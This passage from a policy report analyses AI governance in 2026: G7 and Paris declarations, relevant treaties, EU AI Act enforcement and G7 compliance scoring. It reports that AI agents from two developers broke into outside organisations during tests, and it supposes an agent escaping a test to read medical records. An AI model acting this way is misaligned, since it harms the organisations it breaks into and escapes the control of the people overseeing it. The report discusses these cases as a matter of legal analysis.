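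A missing signature doesn't always reflect a policy. Germany signed in September but not in November, while France did the reverse. Neither has publicly objected to the text the other signed, and the Paris Call welcomes the Call for Control by name. A leader may not sign because officials ran out of time to check the wording, or because another government will get the credit.

### What kind of coalition is this?

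Bahrain signed both 2026 texts, and Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates signed the Call for Control, so neither group of signatories is a coalition of democracies. Neither text uses the words "democracy" or "human rights". The Call for Control says AI should be developed and used in line with international law, which includes human rights treaties, but it does not mention those treaties. By contrast, the Australian government described the 2025 Paris statement as an effort to make AI "human rights-based". The 2026 texts have a narrower subject, which attracted governments that might have refused to sign a text about free speech.

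There are good reasons to include such governments. The United Arab Emirates builds its own AI models and large data centres, and a rule on testing or security that left the country out would not cover them. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on nuclear safeguards despite their different political systems.

Some promises mean less when undemocratic governments sign them. A confidential channel for whistleblowers is much less useful in Bahrain, which has jailed people for criticising the government, than in Norway. The value of "oversight by national authorities" also depends on whether courts and newspapers can question those authorities. The demand that AI stay under human control doesn't specify which humans should control it, so a police force that uses AI to track dissidents could meet that demand.

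Partners who disagree about rights can still exchange test methods and incident warnings. They should be more careful about sharing anything a government could use against its own citizens, such as tools for identifying the people behind anonymous accounts.

Declarations on subjects other than frontier models may attract a wider group of countries. The United Arab Emirates was not on either published list for the Paris Call. The day after the Call, it joined dozens of countries in backing a separate French-led declaration on protecting children from AI, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026).

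### Can a few willing countries make a difference?

Supporters of small groups argue that somebody has to go first, and that six governments can agree on a standard form for test results in a few weeks, then try it out and fix its mistakes before others adopt it. Standards against money laundering spread this way. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 with 16 members, and more than 200 countries and territories have since committed to its standards. A small group can also keep wording that the full G7 would remove. The Paris Call, for example, includes a commitment on loss of control, which no G7 leaders' statement has.

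However, the United States was a member of the Financial Action Task Force from the start, and banks everywhere need access to dollars. The Paris Call has no comparable source of pressure. On this view, it will change little until the United States signs, because most of the leading developers are there.

Some AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed for themselves. If OpenAI builds a reliable way to shut down a model during training, it works in California whether or not the US government has signed anything. The companies were also keener to sign than their governments. The ten companies on the first list include at least one from every G7 country, such as Domyn from Italy, Sakana AI from Japan, Synthesia from Britain and Black Forest Labs from Germany, but only two of the seven governments were on that list.

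This is only a partial answer, for two reasons. First, Google and Meta did not sign, so the commitments don't cover two of the largest developers. Second, a company that can choose among several pledges may choose the least demanding one. Google has signed another pledge, the Dumfries House Principles, alongside Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft. It sets out ten principles for a "human-centred" approach to AI. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted the principles, which followed a meeting hosted by King Charles III in Scotland.

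The US government can also overrule a company's promise. Suppose Anthropic agreed under the Paris Call to let Finnish evaluators examine a new model before release. The US government could require a licence for that access, as it did for all foreign users in June, and Anthropic would have to follow the law over the declaration. The promises that depend least on the US government are those a company can carry out internally, such as shutdown mechanisms, protection for internal researchers and honest disclosure of known risks.

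A small group can achieve something without the United States, mostly by agreeing on methods and publishing what it learns. It can't offer much protection against a reckless American developer that refuses to cooperate. The six governments could show that the group is useful by opening the repository with a few real test results, even if only France and Canada contribute at first.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

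Britain will try to bring in the countries that stayed out. It takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham told Macron's meeting that AI would be at the top of the agenda. He set out the plan on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a text from his office that calls on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. It also proposes a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

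Most of this overlaps with the two autumn texts, but the forum is different. The G20 includes the United States, China, India and Russia, so an agreement there would cover nearly all frontier developers. It would also be much harder to reach. Of the 19 countries in the G20, only Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye were on the first list for the Call for Control. The G20 normally works by consensus, though its leaders adopted a declaration in Johannesburg in 2025 while the United States boycotted the summit. Britain could also seek a declaration without the United States, but a compact on frontier AI that left it out would repeat the main weakness of the Paris Call.

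Burnham has begun to line up partners. On 12 November, British and Norwegian ministers agreed to look for ways their countries' initiatives could reinforce cooperation across international forums. Norway's prime minister heads the list of signatories to the Call for Control, so the agreement could connect that effort with Burnham's. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that the agreement creates no legal rights or obligations.

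The plan could also delay legislation at home. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A parliamentary committee had called for such a bill in September. If the G20 talks are slow, Britain could spend 2027 asking other countries for independent checks that its own law doesn't require.

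A G20 negotiation would most likely produce something like the New Delhi declaration, with many signatures and few duties. Britain could avoid this by splitting the compact in two. All the members might accept a short first part in which each names an office that can be reached at any hour when an AI system from another country causes trouble. The United States and China could agree to that without slowing down any developer. Willing countries could then sign a second part with test standards and dates, which the others could join later.

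## Which commitments are legally binding, and who can enforce them?

The declarations governments signed in autumn 2026 create no legal duties, and neither does any G7 text. The binding rules on these harms come mainly from two older treaties, one on cybercrime and one on the sexual abuse of children, and from the EU's AI Act. A third treaty deals specifically with AI but has not taken effect. National courts, police and regulators mostly enforce these rules, because none of the three treaties has a court of its own.

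### From "could" to a court order

The table runs from the weakest wording to the strongest.

| Legal force | Example | What happens if someone ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| An option | A high-level G7 group on frontier models (October 2026) | Nothing, since nobody promised anything |
| Encouragement | More dialogue between cybersecurity agencies (June 2026) | Nothing |
| A request with an escape clause | The Cyber Expert Group should share more information "as appropriate" | Critics can complain but can't easily prove a failure |
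| A political commitment | Leaders are "strongly committed" to prohibiting child sexual abuse material | Embarrassment |
| A treaty that a state has signed but not ratified | The AI convention, for Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States | The state must not undermine the treaty's purpose but need not carry it out |
| A ratified treaty in force | The cybercrime convention, for all seven G7 members | Other parties can object, and a committee can raise the matter |
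| A law that courts or regulators apply | The EU AI Act and national criminal codes | Fines, limits on sales or prison |

A treaty on crime requires each state to pass its own law against an offence, which that state's police and courts then enforce. A state that doesn't pass the law breaks the treaty, but nobody can go to prison there for the offence.

### Three phrases and five questions

Three short commitments from the G7's 2026 texts show how much the wording matters. Leaders agreed to the first two at Évian in June, and the third comes from the French presidency's October statement on frontier models.

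| Question | Prohibiting child abuse material | Sharing cyber information | Creating a high-level group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who promises? | The leaders | Nobody directly; the leaders ask the Cyber Expert Group | Nobody |
| What act? | Prohibit making, altering and distributing it | "Enhance information sharing" | Perhaps set up a group |
| By when? | No date | No date | No date |
| With what qualifier? | "In accordance with national circumstances and legal frameworks" | "As appropriate" | It is only one option |
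| Who checks? | Ministers, who should assess progress on children's safety by the end of 2026 | Nobody | Nobody |

A member would breach the first promise if it legalised the sale of abuse images of real children, however "national circumstances" is interpreted. No G7 government is likely to do that. It is more realistic that a member's law doesn't cover images of invented children, and that government could cite the G7 leaders' "national circumstances" qualifier in its defence.

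A breach of the second commitment is possible in theory but almost impossible to show. If the Cyber Expert Group circulated twelve warnings in the year before the summit and three in the year after, that would look like a failure to "enhance" anything, but the group could reply that only three warnings were appropriate. Outsiders also wouldn't know either number, because the G7 leaders didn't ask the group to publish them.

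Nobody can breach the third. If the ministers never mention the high-level group again, they will have kept their word.

Under the treaties on crime, by contrast, each party "shall adopt such legislative and other measures as may be necessary" to make an act an offence. A lawyer can check compliance by reading the country's criminal code.

### The treaty written for AI

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first binding international treaty on AI. Parties must ensure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess risks, offer remedies when AI use violates people's rights, and consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium. The treaty covers cyberattacks and loss of control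 only indirectly, through their effects on people's rights.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, but only the EU has ratified the treaty, in May 2026. Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States have signed but not ratified it. France, Germany and Italy have not signed separately, but the EU's ratification covers their territory.

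The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe states. The EU is not a Council of Europe member, so the convention needs at least four more ratifications, three of them from members such as the United Kingdom, Norway or Switzerland. Ratification by Canada, Japan and the United States alone would not bring it into force.

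**Private companies.** Parties must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies working for them. For all other companies, parties must address the risks, either by applying the convention's obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures" (European Commission, 2025). The EU and Norway chose to apply the obligations, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures.

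This option matters a great deal for frontier models because private companies build nearly all of them. A government that ratified the treaty and chose "other appropriate measures" might argue that a voluntary code was enough. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), whose members come from national parliaments, had always wanted the treaty to cover private companies. It later urged member states to recognise that the convention applies in full to these companies, according to *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* by CAIDP, an American research group. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), a post on the legal blog Opinio Juris, warns that the lack of clarity makes the law less certain and predictable. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* traces how the treaty handles public and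 private actors to the setting in which states negotiated it.

Parties to the Council of Europe's AI convention don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security, although those activities must still respect international law. Opinio Juris calls this a "blanket exemption" and points out that it applies regardless of who carries out the work. A private contractor for an intelligence agency could therefore be exempt. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly tried to narrow the exemption.

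The convention also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) notes. But the exclusion doesn't apply if testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention would probably cover an agent that escaped a test and read people's medical records.

Once the convention is in force, its parties will meet as a Conference of the Parties. Each party must report within two years of joining and periodically after that, and must set up its own oversight. The Conference can help settle disputes and recommend how to interpret the convention, but it can't fine a government or order a company to do anything.

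### The Budapest Convention on cybercrime

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), usually called the Budapest Convention, has been in force since 2004. All seven G7 countries have ratified it, with France and the United States first in 2006 and Canada last in 2015, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Cybercrime*. Parties must make it a crime to break into a computer, intercept private data, damage data, disrupt a system, or commit fraud or forgery by computer. They must also criminalise child sexual abuse material online.

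None of these offences depends on which tool the criminal uses, so someone who tells an AI agent to break into a hospital's computers commits the same offence as someone who types the commands.

The Budapest Convention does not cover accidents, because it applies only to intentional acts. In the Medicare case, prosecutors relying on this kind of offence would have to show that a person meant the agent to gain access without permission. Some G7 members require more than intentional access. Canada requires a dishonest purpose, and the United States requires an intent to obtain data. The convention is therefore poorly suited to cases where developers lose control of a test, though it is well suited to prosecuting criminals who use AI.

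The convention also covers programs designed or adapted mainly for hacking. A general-purpose model wouldn't normally qualify, since most customers use it for other things, but a copy a criminal had retrained to attack banks might. Germany, Japan and the United States each limited their duties on such tools when they joined.

The rules on evidence may be as useful as the list of crimes, for example if Japanese police trace an attack on a hospital to an account with an American AI company.

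1. **The police call a duty officer.** Every party must have a contact point that works day and night. The American one is in the Justice Department, in a section with 40 lawyers who specialise in computer crime.
2. **American authorities have the records preserved** for at least 60 days, so that the company doesn't delete them in the meantime.
3. **Japan sends a formal request** for the contents, which the Justice Department reviews under American law.
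4. **The company hands over the records**, and Japanese prosecutors can use them in court.

The third step can take months. A later protocol (text published by the UK government, 2022) lets investigators ask a company in another country directly for a subscriber's details, but only if both countries have also joined the protocol.

### The Lanzarote Convention on child protection

The Council of Europe's convention on the sexual exploitation and abuse of children, known as the Lanzarote Convention, has been in force since 2010. It covers abuse, grooming and abuse images, as well as prevention and help for victims. France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom are parties, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Convention on the Protection of Children against Sexual Exploitation*. Canada, Japan and the United States are not, although countries outside Europe may join, as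 Tunisia has. Russia is also a party, so ratifying the treaty doesn't make a country a close partner.

A committee of the parties checks how states carry out the convention. It reviews all of them at once on a single theme and sometimes issues opinions on what the convention means, according to a document from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Reviewing states together makes them easy to compare, but it is slow. The round on sexual images that children make of themselves ran from 2017 to 2022, during which time image generators went from research projects to consumer products.

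### Must images of an invented child be a crime?

Both treaties predate AI tools that generate photorealistic images from text, but the Budapest definition includes "realistic images" of a minor, and the Lanzarote definition covers real or simulated conduct.

On 2 June 2026, the committees for the two treaties met together for the first time and issued a joint statement that the relevant articles cover AI-generated and AI-altered material (Council of Europe, 2026). The Council of Europe's *Creating, altering and distributing AI-generated child sexual abuse material is criminalised* describes the provisions as "technology-neutral". The statement carries weight because it comes from the parties' own representatives, but it doesn't amend either treaty.

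It also doesn't remove reservations, the statements by which a state excludes part of a treaty when it joins. The two treaties allow different ones:

- **Under Budapest**, a state may refuse to apply the clause on realistic images altogether. It then has no duty under that clause to ban even their distribution.
- **Under Lanzarote**, a state may exempt only the production and possession of images of a child who doesn't exist. It must still ban distribution.

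The table shows what each G7 member accepted.

| Member | Budapest: realistic images | Lanzarote: images of a non-existent child | Treaty duty to ban them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | No reservation | Not a party | Yes |
| France | No reservation | No reservation | Yes |
| Germany | No reservation | Production and possession excluded | Yes, with a small gap |
| Italy | No reservation | No reservation | Yes |
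| Japan | Excluded, except where its child pornography law applies | Not a party | Largely no |
| United Kingdom | Excluded | No reservation | Yes, under Lanzarote |
| United States | Accepted only as far as its Constitution allows | Not a party | In part |

The British row is consistent because the United Kingdom's opt-out applies only to Budapest. It opted out when it joined in 2011 because Scotland had no offence for realistic images that didn't come from a photograph of a real person. It made no such reservation to Lanzarote in 2018, so it has the full duty under that treaty.

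Germany did the reverse. It justified its Lanzarote reservation by arguing that, if no real child appears and nobody intends to share the image, the link to any interest the law protects is too weak. But Germany has no reservation on realistic images under Budapest, which covers having them on a computer and producing them for distribution. A reservation to one treaty doesn't cancel a duty under another, so on paper Germany keeps little more than the freedom not to punish someone for making an image with no plan to share it.

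Japan's child pornography law protects real children, so its reservation removes most of the treaty duty on images of wholly invented children. The United States said it would still punish some conduct, such as distributing obscene material. Both reservations match the gaps in national law described earlier.

The gaps can affect police work in other countries. If Italian investigators found someone in Japan making images of invented children, they might be unable to get help because the act wasn't clearly a crime there. Japan could close the gap by changing its law and withdrawing the reservation, as Iceland did in 2012. This would be harder for the United States because Congress can't override the Constitution with an ordinary law.

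### Europe's power to fine developers

The EU AI Act is the only instrument covered here that lets a regulator fine frontier developers. It applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Some American states, including California, have smaller penalties.

The strictest duties for developers of general-purpose models concern those with "systemic risk", meaning that they could seriously affect public health, safety, security or fundamental rights across the EU. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must:

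- test the model, including by simulating attacks on it;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- record serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on.

These duties are broader than those in any G7 text, and companies must comply with them. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, examine a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market.

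It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million, since 3% would be only €3 million. Developers can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice. A large developer would probably lose more money by losing access to the European market than by paying the fine.

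### The first test of those powers

The AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into outside organisations during tests in the summer. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the inquiry on 14 October. The companies had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relayed the Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the questions covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

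Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU. Opening an investigation would not mean that OpenAI or Anthropic had broken the law.

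Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the act applies at all. The act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and both incidents happened during testing. The companies have a good defence if lawmakers wanted to exempt laboratories until they had a product to sell.

The Commission can respond by citing other parts of the same law. The duty to assess systemic risks covers risks from a model's development, as well as its sale and use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exclusion also ends once a model is on the market, so the Commission's case is much stronger for any model that Europeans could already use at the time of the break-in.

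A third argument is that an agent that hacks a real company is being tested "in real world conditions", which the exclusion doesn't cover. This argument is weaker because the act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and these agents were meant to stay inside a simulated or isolated environment.

If the companies win, the EU's strictest rules will apply to finished models but not to the kind of test in which the 2026 break-ins happened, and lawmakers would have to amend the act to cover those tests. A win for the Commission would have effects well beyond Europe, because a developer can't easily run safe tests for European customers and careless ones for everyone else.

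### How a voluntary promise can still bite

Although no court can enforce a G7 statement, its content can end up in something a court does enforce.

The AI convention, in the text published by the Council of the EU, defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The OECD's non-binding AI principles use almost the same wording. The EU AI Act has a similar definition, so wording from a non-binding document now helps determine which products fall under European law.

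The EU has a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. The European Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, so keeping them could reduce a company's fine.

The US Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that make deceptive claims. In 2015 it settled with 13 companies that had falsely said they took part in a voluntary privacy scheme between the United States and the EU. It could bring a similar case against a company that lied about its safety tests in a Hiroshima report.

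Voluntary guidelines on secure AI led to the ETSI specification mentioned earlier. If a contract requires a supplier to follow that specification, the customer can sue if the supplier doesn't.

Breaking a voluntary commitment can damage a company's reputation. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was honouring its commitments. The parliamentarians' letter imposed no penalty, but Google's earlier promise gave them much stronger grounds for complaint.

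**Procurement** is the least developed route. There is no well-documented case of a G7 government requiring companies that bid for public contracts to file a Hiroshima report. Such a rule would be easy to introduce, since the form takes only a few hours and governments are large customers. It would also give companies such as Meta and xAI a reason to file.

### The case for staying with soft law

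The most practical argument for voluntary codes over treaties is that governments can put them in place faster. The G7 agreed the Hiroshima code within months, while Canada took almost 14 years to ratify the Budapest Convention after signing it, and Japan took more than ten. More than two years after the AI convention opened for signature, it has one ratification.

Soft law is also easier to correct. When the first Hiroshima questionnaire proved too loose, the OECD replaced it after 15 months. Changing a treaty usually means negotiating an amendment and then waiting for each parliament to approve it. A limit on computing power that looks sensible one year may cover the wrong models two years later.

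Governments may accept strong wording only because it doesn't bind them. In May 2026, for example, the United States agreed to name the misuse of AI for chemical and biological weapons as a danger. It would probably have studied that wording much longer if a foreign government could have used it in a legal dispute.

### The case for a treaty

A new government can drop its predecessor's political promises, but a treaty stays in force unless the government formally withdraws, which takes a notice period and attracts attention. A treaty also obliges a state to pass laws, while a declaration lets ministers announce an aim without acting on it.

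Only some treaties become outdated as technology changes. The 2001 Budapest Convention included realistic images long before modern image generators existed, and the clause still applies because it describes the harm, not the technology. An AI treaty could likewise cover, for example, any system that enters a computer without permission, without setting a threshold for computing power.

But a treaty can also be weak if it leaves governments discretion, as the reservations on realistic images and the private-sector option in the AI convention do. A precise political promise with a date and a public report may have more effect than a treaty article that each party can satisfy in its own way.

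Treaties work well for crimes and evidence, where police need legal authority to get records from abroad. Testing methods change too fast for treaties and are better left to institutes. For duties on developers, national or EU law is stronger than treaties or institutes, because a regulator can inspect a company and fine it.

Governments could also use existing treaties. All seven G7 members and Australia belong to the Budapest Convention, so each has a police contact point available 24 hours a day. They could agree, without a new treaty, to use these contacts whenever one of them learns that an AI agent has broken into a system in another's country. Officials often won't know at first whether a person or a runaway AI test caused the break-in, and the police contact would be a sensible first call in either case.

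## How often are the promises kept, and how is that measured?

No court or regulator checks whether governments keep the G7's political promises. The closest substitute is the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, whose volunteers have graded members on their summit promises every year since 1996. The average score it has given for promises on digital technology, including AI, is 74%. Its latest grades don't cover AI-generated child abuse images, AI-assisted cyberattacks or loss of control.

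### From a communiqué to a percentage

The group follows the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), which teams that study the G20 and the BRICS countries also use.

1. **Analysts find the commitments.** A sentence counts if the members jointly promise to do something in the future and the promise is specific enough to measure. Verbs such as "commit", "pledge" and "will" usually qualify, while "welcome", "note" and "discussed" do not.
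2. **They choose some to study,** about 20 in recent years. The number depends on how many volunteers are available. The set should cover the summit's main themes and every separate document that contains commitments.
3. **They score each member,** including the EU. Full or nearly full compliance earns +1, partial compliance or work in progress earns 0, and failure earns −1.
4. **They average the scores** and convert the result to a percentage by adding 1, dividing by 2 and multiplying by 100.

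If five of the eight members get +1, two get 0 and one gets −1, the scores add up to 4, so the average is +0.5, which becomes 75%. Only five members kept the promise, but a reader could take 75% to mean that six did. If all eight members get 0, the result is 50%, even though none of them has fully kept the promise.

Many kinds of action can count toward a member's score, the weakest being an official mentioning the subject in public. Attending a meeting, assigning staff, spending money and changing the law count for more. Analysts judge these actions together and seldom base a score on only one. For a member with a long record of compliance, they can stop after listing about eight actions. If they search thoroughly and find nothing, the member gets −1.

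These rules would leave out much of what the G7 wrote in 2026. The leaders' demand that digital services "must" detect and remove abuse material is addressed to companies, so it isn't a commitment by the members. The annual reports cover only leaders' promises, so they leave out the ministers' principles on children and the October chair's statement. The leaders' pledge to prohibit abuse material would qualify. Their request to the Cyber Expert Group probably would too, because the members control that group.

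### What the scores are

*G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026), by the research group's director, reports 74% compliance with the G7's commitments on AI and quantum technology, and 76% for the United States. For the commitments leaders made at Kananaskis in 2025, it reports that average compliance was 91%, and 84% for the United States.

The 74% figure covers commitments on digital matters generally, as well as on AI and quantum technology. Scott's *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation* counts 332 such commitments, starting with the "digital divide" in 2000. Analysts have assessed 22 of them, or about one in fifteen. On those 22, Scott puts the United Kingdom first with 90% and Italy last with 51%. The G7's average for all subjects is 78%.

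With only 22 commitments, Scott's yearly figures also can't average as little as 74%. The lowest are 72% in 2019 and 75% in 2018, while 2000, 2023 and 2024 all scored above 90%. Either the true average is higher or the account leaves out some low-scoring years.

The 91% is easier to check, because van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, give every member's score. They cover 20 of the summit's 148 commitments. Six are digital:

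| What the leaders promised in 2025 | All members | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Promote investment in quantum technology | 100% | +1 |
| Work with poorer countries to close digital divides | 94% | +1 |
| Keep funding programmes that help small firms adopt AI | 88% | 0 |
| Promote security that quantum computers can't break | 88% | +1 |
| Train people for jobs in the quantum sector | 88% | 0 |
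| Use AI in energy systems and supply chains | 88% | +1 |

The American scores come to 83%, one percentage point below Kirton's figure. Only two of the six promises are mainly about AI, and both are about using more of it. Scott counts roughly 47 commitments on AI by the leaders that year, so about 45 were not assessed.

Across all 20 commitments, members averaged 80%, down from 92% for the 2024 summit and 96% for 2023. The EU did best, with 95%, and Japan worst, with 65%.

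**Cybersecurity.** At the 2024 summit in Apulia, Italy, G7 members promised to develop and use tools against state hackers and cybercriminals, and to coordinate better when deciding who was behind an attack. The promise did not mention AI, but it has the best compliance score of any promise closely related to the harms covered here. *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) gave all eight members full marks.

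The 2026 Évian summit had no compliance score by early December, which is normal. The interim report on Kananaskis covered actions up to 28 December 2025 and came out the following March. *2026 Evian Summit Goals Set* (Goheen and Van Nieuwstadt, 2026), written before the summit, listed goals that included cooperation on AI risk assessment and a safer digital space for minors. Those goals can be used to judge what the leaders agreed on, but they don't measure what governments did afterwards.

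The Apulia scores also show that a change of government can affect compliance. The United States scored 95% in December 2024 and 75% in May 2025, after Donald Trump had returned to office, while no other member's score fell. But the United States kept full marks on AI at work and on cybersecurity, so the new administration did not drop all of its predecessor's commitments.

### One AI promise up close

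At Kananaskis, the leaders promised to "sustain investments" in programmes that help small and medium-sized firms adopt AI, including by supporting access to computing power. Canada scored +1 and Japan scored 0.

Canada's spending matches both parts of the promise. *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), lists C$174 million over three years for adoption programmes run by three national AI institutes and a network of innovation clusters. It also lists C$925.6 million for computing capacity, including public supercomputers.

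Japan's score of 0 means partial compliance or work in progress, since a government that did nothing would have received −1. Under the scoring rules, analysts generally give extra weight to anything the leaders name after the word "including". A country that ran good training programmes for small firms but did little about computing power could therefore score 0.

Scores can also change within months. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Interim Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gave France and Germany 0 on this promise, and both had +1 by June. Final scores are usually higher than interim ones because governments have had longer to act.

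Neither score measures whether any small firm benefited. A government could earn +1 for a well-funded programme that few companies used. The same problem would be more serious with a promise on child protection, where a new police unit would count as action even if it found no victims.

### Do easy promises raise the average?

Vague promises can score well. In 2023, G7 leaders said they would "seek to increase trust across our digital ecosystem" and counter authoritarian approaches. The G7 Research Group's *2023 Hiroshima Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024) gave seven of the eight members full marks and Italy 0. The promise is so broad that any G7 government could probably find some action that fits it.

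The lowest score from Kananaskis, 31%, went to a promise to produce a roadmap for trade in critical minerals with a minimum set of criteria. Anyone could check whether the leaders had produced it, so the precise wording made it harder for members to claim success. The wording may not fully explain the low score, because minerals policy is also politically difficult.

Kirton tested whether ambition affects compliance by sorting commitments by their verbs. "Adopt", "build" and "promote" count as ambitious, while "continue", "reaffirm" and "remain committed" do not. For the 1996 summit, compliance averaged 78% for ambitious commitments and 60% for the others. For Kananaskis, as of December 2025, the gap looks much wider, at 78% against 35%.

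Most of that second gap exists because Kirton halved the scores of the less ambitious promises, as a penalty, before comparing them with the rest. Without the penalty, they averaged about 70%, which fits the overall interim score of 75%. The real difference was about eight points.

On this evidence, promises with weak verbs don't raise the average. But a promise's verb is a poor guide to how hard the promise is to keep. "Promote investment in quantum technology" counts as ambitious, although most of these governments were already spending heavily on it. The pledge on child abuse material, in which leaders "remain strongly committed" to prohibition, would count as unambitious, although closing a gap in the criminal law could take a member years.

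A member that had already fully met a promise before the summit can also earn the full score of +1 by not going back on it. This is fair for a promise to ratify a treaty, because a country can't ratify the same treaty twice. But under the same rule, several members could earn full marks on the abuse material pledge just by keeping their criminal codes as they are.

### Which promises get a grade?

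Analysts assessed 14% of the Kananaskis commitments and 4% of the 469 from Apulia. They look first for importance and a good spread of subjects, and may then favour promises that members can act on within a year, that leave enough public evidence and that the analysts already know how to score. This is a sensible use of volunteers' time, but it favours promises that are easy to grade, some of which are also easy to keep.

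The samples are also so small that one promise can shift an average by several percentage points. If analysts had picked a seventh digital promise from Kananaskis and it had scored 50%, the average would have fallen from 91% to 85%.

The evidence comes largely from governments. Analysts use only public sources, starting with official press releases, then international organisations and major news outlets. A government that announces every grant may therefore look better than one that does more without publicising it. Private cooperation is the most likely to be missed, because analysts who find no public trace of it have to record a failure.

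### How the researchers respond

The Global Governance Program acknowledges several of these limits. It warns that the selected promises are not a random sample and that incomplete information probably lowers some scores. It also cautions against assuming that a G7 promise caused an action, because a government may have made the same promise at home or in another forum. To show that the G7 promise caused the action, researchers would have to trace how officials reached the decision.

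Dates alone can't show whether a summit promise led a government to act. Britain announced its ban on abuse-image generators more than a year before the Évian summit. Even if it had announced the ban a month after the summit, ministers would have needed to draft it long before the leaders met.

The Program defends its selection process as systematic and meant to be representative. It also judges governments by what they promised, rather than by what critics think they should have done. This is a good approach, since giving Japan a low score for failing to pass a law it never promised would not measure whether it kept its promises.

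The Program adds that summits have value a score can't capture, such as new principles and private understandings. It also argues that a government may sometimes be wise to break a promise, because circumstances have changed or experts have found a better solution. Both arguments are reasonable, but governments could use either to excuse almost any failure. It would help if a government that changed course said so publicly and explained why.

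Researchers invite corrections and can revise scores when new evidence appears. They also suggest comparing G7 results with how well governments keep promises to their own voters. Canadian governments elected between 2004 and 2011 had fulfilled an average of 33% of their campaign pledges after one year and 72% by the end of their terms. The G7's 80% in one year is higher, but the measures differ. A campaign pledge is often a specific law or tax cut, while a summit promise may only be to "promote" something, and partial compliance with a G7 promise earns 50%.

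### What makes a promise stick

The research group has identified more than 20 features of a promise that might affect compliance, which it calls "compliance catalysts". They include a deadline, a numerical target, money, a named organisation, a task for ministers and a plan to review progress. Analysts record whether each feature is present and compare the scores. *Raising compliance with G20 commitments* uses the same method and also covers features that may lower compliance.

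Rapson and Kirton (2024) describe online simulators that use past results to predict how well members will keep a new promise. The simulators are meant to help officials spot a weak promise early and give it more attention. Other research on the G7 suggests that compliance is more likely when ministers meet on the subject and the group has a formal way of checking progress. Scott also recommends more ministerial meetings on AI. She wants leaders to make more commitments too, but that seems less useful when nobody examines most of the existing ones.

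Repetition may also help. Nicholas Bayne, a scholar of the summits, has argued that they succeed partly because leaders return to hard problems year after year. If he is right, leaders are more likely to keep promises on subjects that stay on the agenda when the presidency changes.

None of this proves that adding a deadline makes a government act, since leaders may put deadlines on the promises they already intend to keep. A better test would compare promises with and without deadlines, made by the same members on the same subject.

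The two Évian texts can serve as a small test of this kind. The leaders set a deadline for the ministers' work on children's safety but none for the Cyber Expert Group. If deadlines and reviews matter, the text on children's safety should lead to more visible action by June 2027. The comparison would be rough, because passing a law on images is a very different task from sharing warnings between banks.

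The Program warns that tight deadlines may also lead governments to do whatever meets the wording fastest instead of what would solve the problem. A promise to "remove 90% of reported images within 48 hours", for instance, could tempt a platform to make reporting harder.

### What would show less child abuse material?

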